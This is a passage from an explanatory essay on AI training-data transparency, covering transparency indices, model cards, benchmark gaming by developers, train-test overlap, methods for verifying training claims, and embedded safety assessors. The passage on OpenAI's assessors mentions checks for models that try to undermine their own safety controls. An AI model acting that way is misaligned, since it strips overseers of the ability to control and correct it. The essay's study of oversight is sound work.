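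Scores also depend on who fills in the report. In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. When companies began reporting in 2024, they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). These disclosures account for much of that year's rise in scores. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The reports that the team had to write itself scored about half as high as the others.

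*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) is a fairer test because it applies the same questions to every model. It scores 41 releases of models that anyone can download on 24 pretraining indicators from the 2025 set, and compares each release with the previous one in its family. Scores fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

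This is weak evidence of a general decline. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about a third of the time. Older releases have also had longer to accumulate documentation, and the sample leaves out closed models such as GPT and Claude. The evidence that openness is low is much stronger than the evidence that it has fallen, though Meta, Mistral and OpenAI do seem to have become more secretive.

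As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is still the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's training data summaries to raise the next set of scores, but many of the summaries published so far have received poor grades.

### The cards on Hugging Face

The Index covers a handful of large companies, while Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many from small teams and individuals. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111 had a model card. The paper gives the share as 44.2%, but its counts work out to 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

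Many of the cards were nearly empty. The researchers searched for keywords to see which sections each card contained:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The figure for training looks good, but only about a third of those sections discussed the training data. More of them covered settings such as the number of passes through the data. Software wrote about 85% of the environmental sections, which suggests that people fill in a field when it takes no effort.

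Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for the second batch of 16 models, but the first batch of 26 did no better than a comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation isn't convincing, because the holiday also fell in the three weeks after the second batch. Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that anyone had chosen a more suitable model.

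Model cards have since become almost universal on popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found them on 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, and 75.2% of the 500 had fields about safety. But many safety sections were general disclaimers that didn't describe what the developer had tested or how the model had failed. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had influenced theirs through synthetic data or distillation. Documentation was no fuller for more popular models, so user demand doesn't seem to be driving it.

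Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that turns a model's page into a machine-readable list of ingredients. On average, the tool could fill only 19.5% of the list's model card section, and it found a named dataset for 39% of models. It may have missed some information written in ordinary prose. The results also depend heavily on the sample. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, while Liang and colleagues had found them in 15.4% of all cards three years earlier.

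### Leaving things out

An incomplete document misleads readers when they don't notice what is missing or when they guess at it. The developer can avoid this by stating plainly what was left out.

In 2024, AI21 Labs told the Index that it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^23 computing operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. In 2025 it gave none of these figures for its new flagship. On environmental impact, it pointed to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes instead. AI21 Labs still ranked third of the thirteen companies, so a reader who saw only the ranking would have missed the change.

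Readers may also assume that an old report still describes a new model with the same family name. Islam and Zaman recommend that each release state which earlier descriptions still apply and which have changed. A developer could do this in a few lines.

### Being vague

A vague statement covers the right subject but gives readers too little information to act on. Meta's descriptions of its Llama training data show how a developer can become vaguer while still giving exact-looking numbers.

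In 2023, Meta gave each named source's share of the first Llama's training mix: about 67% came from Common Crawl, 4.5% from Wikipedia and 4.5% from two book collections, one of them Books3. In 2024, it described Llama 3.1's mix as roughly 50% "general knowledge", 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The Llama 3.1 figures help a researcher who wants to know why the model is good at mathematics, but a novelist can't use them to find out whether Meta trained the model on novels, because "general knowledge" could include any number of them.

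Llama 3.1 nevertheless scored 8 points in Islam and Zaman's audit, compared with 6 for Llama 2. Meta had explained much more about how it cleaned the data, though its score for explaining how it acquired the data fell from 1 to 0.

### Publishing late

Even if a system card is accurate and complete, publishing it weeks after the model's release is too late for people who had to decide on the first day whether to use the model.

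Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card about three weeks later, on April 16. Google said the release was experimental and that documentation would come when the model became generally available. But people could already use the model in the Gemini app, so the "experimental" label made little difference to them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the delay brought scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

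Other developers have published later or not at all. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, but its model card is dated six weeks later, August 20. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4.

California has since made some of these delays illegal. For models above its computing threshold, SB 53 requires developers to publish the transparency report by the day they release the model. This is one of the law's most practical provisions, because anyone can check compliance by comparing the report's publication date with the model's release date.

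### Reporting only the best result

Selective reporting means running several tests, or testing several models, and publishing only the results that look good. Each published number can be correct.

The best-documented case of gaming involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings, and developers quote their rank when they launch a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test unreleased models privately and publish the score of only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4.

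Luck alone can make the best of 27 variants look better than it is. If all the variants were equally good and chance typically moved each score 10 points up or down, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that it had publicly described its testing of unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit more variants. It argued that a simulation in the paper wrongly treated different models as random draws from the same pool, when some are better than others. It also said it made no sense to list scores for models the public couldn't try.

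This reply is right that trying many versions and releasing the best one is ordinary product development, and that votes after release gradually correct for luck. But LMArena's reason for not listing the scores of unreleased models doesn't justify hiding how many there were. Readers should treat the best of 27 versions differently from a single attempt, and Meta could have disclosed the number in one sentence.

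### Optimising for the test

A developer can also train or adjust a model to do well on a particular measure, so that the score rises faster than the quality it is supposed to measure.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put the model second. Meta disclosed in the small print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji and was not available to download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

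LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, and that this one was optimised for chat. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

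Meta did disclose that the model behind the headline score was not the one it released, but in a place where most readers would miss it. Someone who chose the model based on that score would have expected it to rank second, but the version they could download ranked 32nd.

Singh and colleagues also tested how much training on Arena data could help a developer. When they raised the share of this data in fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, their model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that the test was judged by another AI model instead of human voters. So the experiment shows that the data help with questions like the Arena's, but not how much they would help a model in the Arena itself.

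### Test questions in the training data

A high score also means less if the training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called train-test overlap. Suppose 100 of a test's 500 questions were in the training data. A model that gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others will score 67% overall, but 60% is the better guide to how it will do on new questions.

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the programmer Horace He tested it on twenty easy problems from the contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. This could have happened without OpenAI cheating, because people discuss old contest problems and post solutions all over the web.

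Developers can search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in a test. This search misses paraphrases, and the result depends on how long a match has to be. So a developer that reports overlap should give the method, the tests it covers and, ideally, the score with the overlapping questions removed.

Few developers report how much their training data overlaps with test data. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang et al., 2024) examined 30 developers and found that nine made overlap information available. Five published their method and figures, and four released their training data so that others could measure the overlap. The stricter standard in the 2025 Index requires developers to report overlap with the tests they used to evaluate the model's capabilities, and none of the thirteen companies met it. Islam and Zaman found in October 2026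 that none of the 41 releases they examined met it either, though some developers had reported overlap for selected tests or described removing test questions.

This gap is serious because twelve of the thirteen companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce them.

Testing a model on new questions can reveal signs of inflated scores without access to its training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote a fresh set of school mathematics problems to match a widely used older set. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. A drop suggests that a model's old score was inflated, but it doesn't show whether anyone inflated it deliberately.

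### Gaming, ignorance and bad records

A developer may leave information out of a model's documentation to mislead readers, because it never had the information, or because it lost track of it. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies from the document alone.

| Cause | Likely evidence inside the company | Likely evidence outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Messages or test logs in which staff knew of a less flattering result and chose not to publish it | Errors and gaps mostly favour the developer |
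| Honest ignorance | No test or measurement of the point, and no earlier decision to avoid one | The developer admits that it doesn't know, and similar developers don't know either |
| Poor record-keeping | Partial records in different teams, with missing dates or versions | Gaps in harmless subjects as well as embarrassing ones, and better answers when somebody asks |

The Llama 4 case is the easiest to classify because Meta had labelled the variant as experimental and optimised for conversation, so its staff knew the score belonged to a different model from the one they were releasing. Ai2's accidental use of Llama's outputs in OLMo 3 is at the other extreme, because Ai2 had published enough for outsiders to trace the mistake.

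Test questions in the training data are harder to interpret. Copies scattered through billions of web pages are probably accidental. Copies in a small fine-tuning set that staff chose by hand would look much worse, as would a filter that removed questions from some tests but not from those cited in the company's advertising. An investigator would also want to know whether the company measured the overlap and then decided not to publish the result. Not knowing about the overlap is no excuse if managers avoided an easy check because they expected to dislike the result.

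The Index offers some evidence of ordinary disorganisation. After the 2025 team sent out its first scores, companies on average clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators, which raised their scores by nearly 10 points. Some of the information was already public but hard to find. The team wrote the reports for six companies itself, and an AI agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. A hospital or a novelist is unlikely to find a disclosure that specialists can't find in weeks of searching.

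Other gaps are deliberate, but the developers acknowledge them openly. On each of 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary. Google declined to disclose information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as that details of the training data could help people poison it or that computing figures could reveal trade secrets. Readers may doubt these reasons, but an open refusal isn't gaming because it doesn't mislead anyone.

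### Gaming the Index

A company could game the Index as well. All points count equally, so it could get a respectable score with little effort by publishing policies and withholding information about its training data. Every company in the 2025 edition got the points for a change log and terms of use, and the lowest scorers earned many of their points from documents about use after release. The five large American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a high one.

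Some indicators are also lenient. A company that depends on someone else for information can earn the point by explaining this and naming who has it. That is fair to a company that can't know the information, but it can make a score look more informative than it is. Writer, for example, got full marks on usage data, although no company in the Index published detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

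In 2025 the team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples. IBM may have been trying to score well, but it may equally have been following instructions, and it supplied a good deal of substance, including costs and access to its training data for outsiders such as auditors. Wan and colleagues present the similarity as a benefit because standard answers are easier to compare.

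The Index team doesn't answer the charge of gaming directly, but it has changed the Index in ways that make gaming harder. It acknowledges that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, and has tightened those indicators. It also publishes each company's answers, so readers don't have to rely on the total score. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the Human Development Index, which compares living standards across countries, also changed its method several times after criticism and is still widely trusted. Changing the questions makes it harder for companies to tailor their disclosures to the test, but it also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, as the 2025 results show.

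The team wants companies to respond to the Index, so a company that publishes its data sources only to earn a point is still doing what the team wants. The problem is answers that earn the point but are uninformative or false. Two careful scorers can catch an uninformative answer, but like the graders of the EU summaries, they can't catch a false one without access to the training data.

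## How a disclosure can be checked

Whether outsiders can catch a false disclosure depends on what it claims. If a developer says it never trained on a novel, one page of that novel in its training data disproves the claim, but a test of the model that finds no trace of the novel is only weak evidence that the claim is true. If the developer says its data "may include" copyrighted material, nobody can disprove the statement, because it is true whether or not the data includes any.

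### Guessing from the finished model

Most outsiders have only the finished model to work with. *Membership inference* means using a model's behaviour to guess whether a particular document was in its training data. It exploits a side effect of training: models usually predict text they have seen a little better than similar text they haven't. A tester would go through these steps:

1. Run the document through the model and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next.
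2. Average the results into one score.
3. Correct for how predictable the text is anyway, since a software licence is easier to predict than a poem. One way is to compare the score with that of another model that never saw the document.
4. Score some documents that were certainly in the data and some that certainly weren't, and choose a cut-off that separates them as well as possible.
5. Treat any document that scores above the cut-off as a member of the training data.

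Suppose a test of this kind flags 60% of the documents a model was trained on and wrongly flags 5% of other documents. A writers' association runs it on 1,000 books, of which the developer used 100 for training. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Only 60 of its 105 positive results, or 57%, are correct. It also misses 40 of the books the developer used.

The 57% depends heavily on how many of the books were in the data. If the developer had used only 10 of them, 11% of the positive results would be right, and if it had used 500, 92% would be. The association ran the test because it doesn't know that number.

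These invented error rates are generous. Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. A large model is trained on trillions of words, and most documents appear only a few times, so each has little effect on the model. Some of the better published results are also unreliable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that, in existing trials, documents from the training data often differ in other ways from the documents they are compared with. If all the comparison documents are newer, for example, a test can do well just by separating old text from new.

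Pooling many documents helps. A newspaper could check whether a model predicts 50,000 of its published articles better, on average, than similar unpublished ones. The novelist could compare her published chapters with old drafts in the same way, though editing may have made the published chapters easier to predict. Both would need the model's word-by-word probabilities, which most chatbots don't show.

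### Getting the model to recite

In a completion test, the tester gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. If it does, that seems to be much better evidence that the passage was in its training data.

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models can complete passages exactly without having trained on exact copies of them. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

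The 40% figure damages the novelist's case less than it seems to. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment's design on a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, found that the passages the model had memorised were often software licences and other boilerplate. A recited licence is weak evidence, but if a model recites half a page of an obscure novel, the most likely explanation is still that its training data contained the page or a near-copy, which would matter to the novelist almost as much.

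The same paper also reports a problem for membership queries. As with test questions, developers usually look for a shared run of text, such as 50 characters for GPT-4 or eight tokens for Llama 3. For each of six texts, Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning datasets that shared no run of the chosen length with the text but still taught the model to complete it. This takes deliberate effort, so it is unlikely to happen by accident. But a law that gave the novelist a right to a yes-or-no answer about her book would have to define a match, and a dishonest developer could train on the book in pieces just too short to meet that definition, then answer "no".

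### Testing a model's parentage

Outsiders can more easily check a developer's claim that it built its model from scratch. If two developers have published their models' weights, a tester can compare the weights to see whether one model was derived from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models with the same design as Llama 2 and correctly identified every related pair.

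Sometimes a model's abilities are enough to check a disclosure about where they came from. In 2024, a group that included Stanford students released a model called Llama3-V, which could read ancient characters from a collection of bamboo slips at Tsinghua University. A Chinese team had scanned and labelled those slips for its own model and had never published the data. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as the Chinese team's model. Its developers apologised and withdrew it.

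It is much harder to show that one model learned from another's outputs, since no weights pass between them and later fine-tuning can hide the source. In the test case, the new model and Version 3 also started from the same base, so they would resemble each other even if Version 3 had written none of the fine-tuning examples. A resemblance therefore couldn't confirm the 40% figure, or even that Version 3 wrote any of the examples.

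### Planting a marker

A writer who plans ahead can get better evidence than ordinary membership inference provides, because that method has no known error rate. She generates 1,000 random strings of letters and digits, hides one on her web pages, and keeps the other 999 private. Later she checks which string a model predicts best. If the model was not trained on the published string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

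Planting a marker takes very little effort, but it must appear many times in the training data to be detectable. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted invented passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect passages of moderate length repeated 100 times, but they could distinguish longer passages repeated 1,000 times from unused ones about three times in four.

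A developer can defeat markers unintentionally, because it normally removes duplicates and gibberish when it cleans the data. A marker on the novelist's website would show only that the developer took pages from that site, not whether it used a pirated copy of the book.

AI developers can use a similar method on each other. Shen and colleagues suggest that developers could find out whether competitors had trained on their models' outputs by watermarking them, which makes certain words slightly more likely in a secret pattern. Sander and colleagues (2024) detected such a pattern in a fine-tuned model when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning text carried it. If Version 3's outputs had carried a watermark, someone with the key to the pattern could probably tell that the new model had learned from them, but not that they made up exactly 40% of the examples.

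### Recording the training

A developer can make its disclosure more believable by keeping a record as it trains the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this record a training transcript. It contains the training settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. A checker could start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy.

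Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the checker has to repeat only a sample. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the developer has falsified 10 of them. A checker who repeats 50 segments at random has a 40% chance of hitting a falsified one. To get a 95% chance, the checker would have to repeat about 260, or roughly a quarter of the training. For a leading model, that would cost far more than any university could afford, and probably more than most governments would be willing to spend.

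*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a check that takes less computation because it runs the model without retraining it. Models are temporarily better at predicting whatever they have just trained on. A checker can therefore take the weights saved at the end of a segment of training and measure how well they predict the data the developer claims to have used. Data that the model never saw won't show the temporary improvement. The method also requires the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the developer can't search afterwards for numbers that make a false transcript fit.

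Choi and colleagues report that these checks caught a wide range of attacks, including every known attack on earlier schemes. But they tested them on language models of about a billion parameters at most, and some ways of cheating remain difficult to catch:

- *Adding a little data.* Computers don't reproduce a training run exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences, and a small undeclared dataset could hide among them.
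- *Starting early.* *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on privately scraped data first and then, with a clean transcript, on the approved data. The record has to begin with random weights to rule this out.
- *Mislabelling the source.* A transcript can show that a file went into the model, but not who wrote the file or whether the developer had a licence for it.

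The last limit matters most for provenance. In the test case, a perfect transcript would show that the developer used a certain file for 40% of the fine-tuning. To show that Version 3 wrote that file, the developer would also need a record of Version 3 generating it.

The checker must also see at least part of the data, and few developers would allow that. In principle, a *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this problem. It lets a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly on data matching a published digital fingerprint, without revealing the data. The checker doesn't have to trust the developer or repeat the training.

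These proofs take a long time to produce. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) proved training steps for an image model with 10 million parameters. Each step used 16 images and took about 15 minutes to prove, though checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving one pass through 50,000 images, or 3,125 steps, would take over a month. Leading language models are many thousands of times larger and process millions of tokens at each step. Like a transcript, a proof also would not show where the files came from, because a pirated book can be fingerprinted just as well as a licensed one.

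### Letting someone in

Companies solved a similar problem with their financial accounts by letting auditors see the books. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's assessors are more like auditors than like the resident bank examiners to which Anthropic compares them, because bank examiners work for the government.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people got company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what falls into them.

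OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors and narrower terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

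| | Auditor of a listed US company | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, through a committee of its directors | No fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and use of its models | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| What they may see | Whatever records the audit requires | Much of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Material agreed for each project, including some training data |
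| Who may redact | Nobody can edit the opinion | Anthropic, in set categories | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| What they publish | A short opinion on the accounts | Reports that state whether redactions affected the conclusions | Reports on their findings and limits; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The OpenAI assessors have less freedom than the table suggests. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, and that Transluce doesn't have access comparable to an employee's. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it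 independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

### What an assessor can catch

METR has already shown the value of reading both the public and private versions of a document. In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version, which added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have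 told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

No outsider could have discovered this by testing a model. Finding it took about eleven weeks, some fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a small effort for a company of Anthropic's size.

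Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about the pace of Anthropic's research, as the section on unplanned capabilities described. Audit opinions also leave out most of the evidence, so the redaction alone doesn't make an assessor worse than an auditor. Investors accept audit opinions because auditors apply shared accounting rules, a public board inspects their work, and investors can sue them. If a company withholds records, its auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and the company will be in trouble with the SEC.

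AI assessors have almost none of this support. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute. Claims about training data are easier to standardise. For example, an assessor could check the claim that an earlier model wrote 40% of the examples about as easily as an auditor can check a figure for unsold stock.

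Independence is harder to judge. The client pays the auditor, which can compromise the audit. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't isolate the effect of who pays.

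METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. But METR depends on companies for access, which they can withdraw. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. He points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, as METR discloses, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR has since disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the threshold, which counts somewhat against his conclusion, but Gyges is right that METR has no power to insist on anything. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support assessors' funding, access and independence.

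None of the assessors has announced that it will check a training data summary. Their projects are about dangerous behaviour and the speed of research. Apollo comes closest, because it will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining controls, and OpenAI has agreed to show it the relevant training data and records of changes to the training. An assessor with such access could also count how many training examples an earlier model wrote, or check the data against a list of pirated books, but nobody has asked one to do so yet. Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it can't share publicly, so the public might see only the assessor's conclusion.

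### Which claims rest on trust

A determined outsider can check only a few provenance claims today. The table lists who could prove each claim false, assuming the developer hasn't published its data.

| Developer's claim | Who could show that it is false |
|---|---|
| "We did not build this model on another company's open model" | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| "We did not train on a competitor's outputs" | The competitor, if it watermarked them |
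| "We removed the test questions" | Researchers with fresh questions can raise doubts; proof requires the data |
| "We did not train on this book" | The author, if the model recites long passages; otherwise someone with the data |
| "An earlier model wrote 40% of the fine-tuning examples" | Someone with the files and the records of who or what wrote them |
| "The people in the data consented" or "we paid our data workers fairly" | The people concerned |
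| "This ability came from general training in coding" | Someone who can repeat part of the training without the suspected data |

The evidence for most of these claims is inside the company. If a developer publishes its training data, as the Apertus developers did, readers can check claims about what the data contain, but they must still trust that nothing was left out. Shen and colleagues similarly say that it is feasible to test whether a model trained on the data a developer discloses, but very hard to show that the developer disclosed everything, unless the tester already knows what to look for.

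Nobody can tell from a finished model whether a worker in Nairobi got the promised wage. Shen and colleagues therefore expect regulators to rely on complaints from workers, data vendors and copyright owners to check some claims. Some of the developer's employees would also know if a training data summary was false. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, which should include a false statement under AB 2013. A lawsuit can also force a developer to produce its records, as happened with Anthropic's pirated books.

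## Whether developers owe this to the public

A developer may hold nearly all the evidence about where its model's abilities came from and still have no duty to publish it. Companies keep many secrets that outsiders would like to know. The argument for a public duty needs five premises:

1. Developers know facts about provenance that other people can't discover.
2. Other people hold rights, or make decisions, that depend on those facts.
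3. Publishing the facts would change those decisions or the developers' conduct.
4. Telling only regulators, auditors or business buyers would not work as well.
5. The costs of publishing don't outweigh the gain.

A good objection may only narrow the duty to disclose a fact. The developer might still owe disclosure to fewer people, in less detail, or at a later date.

### What only developers know

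Hardly anyone denies that developers know things outsiders can't find out. A developer that fights disclosure in court has to insist on this, because information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) states that the company "undeniably holds trade secrets" in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods of cleaning them. If rivals with money and engineers can't discover these facts, members of the public, such as novelists, can't either.

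Even a lawsuit may not reveal everything a model was trained on. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material for its AI tool. The judge said the chance that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The copyright owners had a court's help in getting Meta's records and still had to argue about whether the list was complete.

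The premise is much weaker for causes. In the test case, not even the developer knew why its model could break into computers. Developers also lose track of ordinary facts, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude 4 on Claude 3's inventions. So a duty to publish can reasonably cover what a developer has recorded or could easily find out, and require it to say what it hasn't checked.

### Whose rights and decisions depend on the facts

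xAI denies that consumers need any of this. It argues that most of them care only about how well the finished model works, that they can't judge a dataset without technical training, and that test results in model cards help them more.

xAI is largely right about what someone choosing a chatbot needs to know. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, opposes xAI and argues that some consumers need more. It mentions parents who worry that a chatbot learned from images of child abuse, but AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose whether their data contained such images. It also mentions financial advisers who must understand the tools they use for clients, and a traffic model that predicts weekends badly because it learned only from weekday commutes. A buyer could discover that fault faster by testing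 the model on a weekend than by reading about its training data.

The brief's point about liability is better. A company that uses a model may be liable for its supplier's breaches of copyright or privacy law, and testing the model's answers will not reveal how the supplier got the data.

The people with the strongest claims, though, often aren't customers. The novelist's interest in whether a developer copied her books doesn't depend on how well the model writes. xAI's objection doesn't affect her. A tougher objection is that if training on books is fair use, her rights don't depend on whether the developer used hers. But she may still have a claim over how the developer got its copies, as the authors who sued Anthropic did, and she may want to know what a licence is worth before she sells one.

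### Whether publishing would change anything

Schneider and Ben-Shahar reject this premise for mandated disclosure in general, and the evidence on restaurant grades and prospectuses supports their view more for ordinary readers than for intermediaries. There is little direct evidence either way for AI. The current summaries haven't changed much, but they are so vague that we can infer little from this about what precise ones would do.

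Other critics worry that disclosure rules make it easier for lawmakers to avoid regulating what companies do. Events in California lend this worry some support. In 2024 the Governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and a year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires them to publish information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology recommend disclosure as the "lightest touch mode of regulation", and these critics dislike it for that reason. In the test case, a sentence admitting that the developer had not tested for attack ability would not have protected any network, but a rule requiring the test might have.

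Defenders reply that people need facts to enforce rules. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) calls transparency "often the first step toward accountability". Disclosure helps people enforce substantive rules that already exist. Copying books from the pirated libraries, for example, was open to legal challenge long before anyone trained a chatbot, but authors couldn't challenge Anthropic's downloads until they learned of them.

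That reply doesn't help much where no rule exists. If a developer may lawfully release a coding model without testing it, publishing that it skipped testing can embarrass the developer or prompt a legislature to act, but it gives nobody a remedy. The concern that disclosure will substitute for regulation therefore doesn't remove the duty to publish, but it does give lawmakers a good reason to do more than require disclosure.

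### Whether officials or buyers would be enough

A developer can disclose more to a regulator than to the public. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls SB 53's trade secret exceptions a "safety valve" that lowers the risk of a constitutional challenge, though they may also defeat some of the purpose of transparency.

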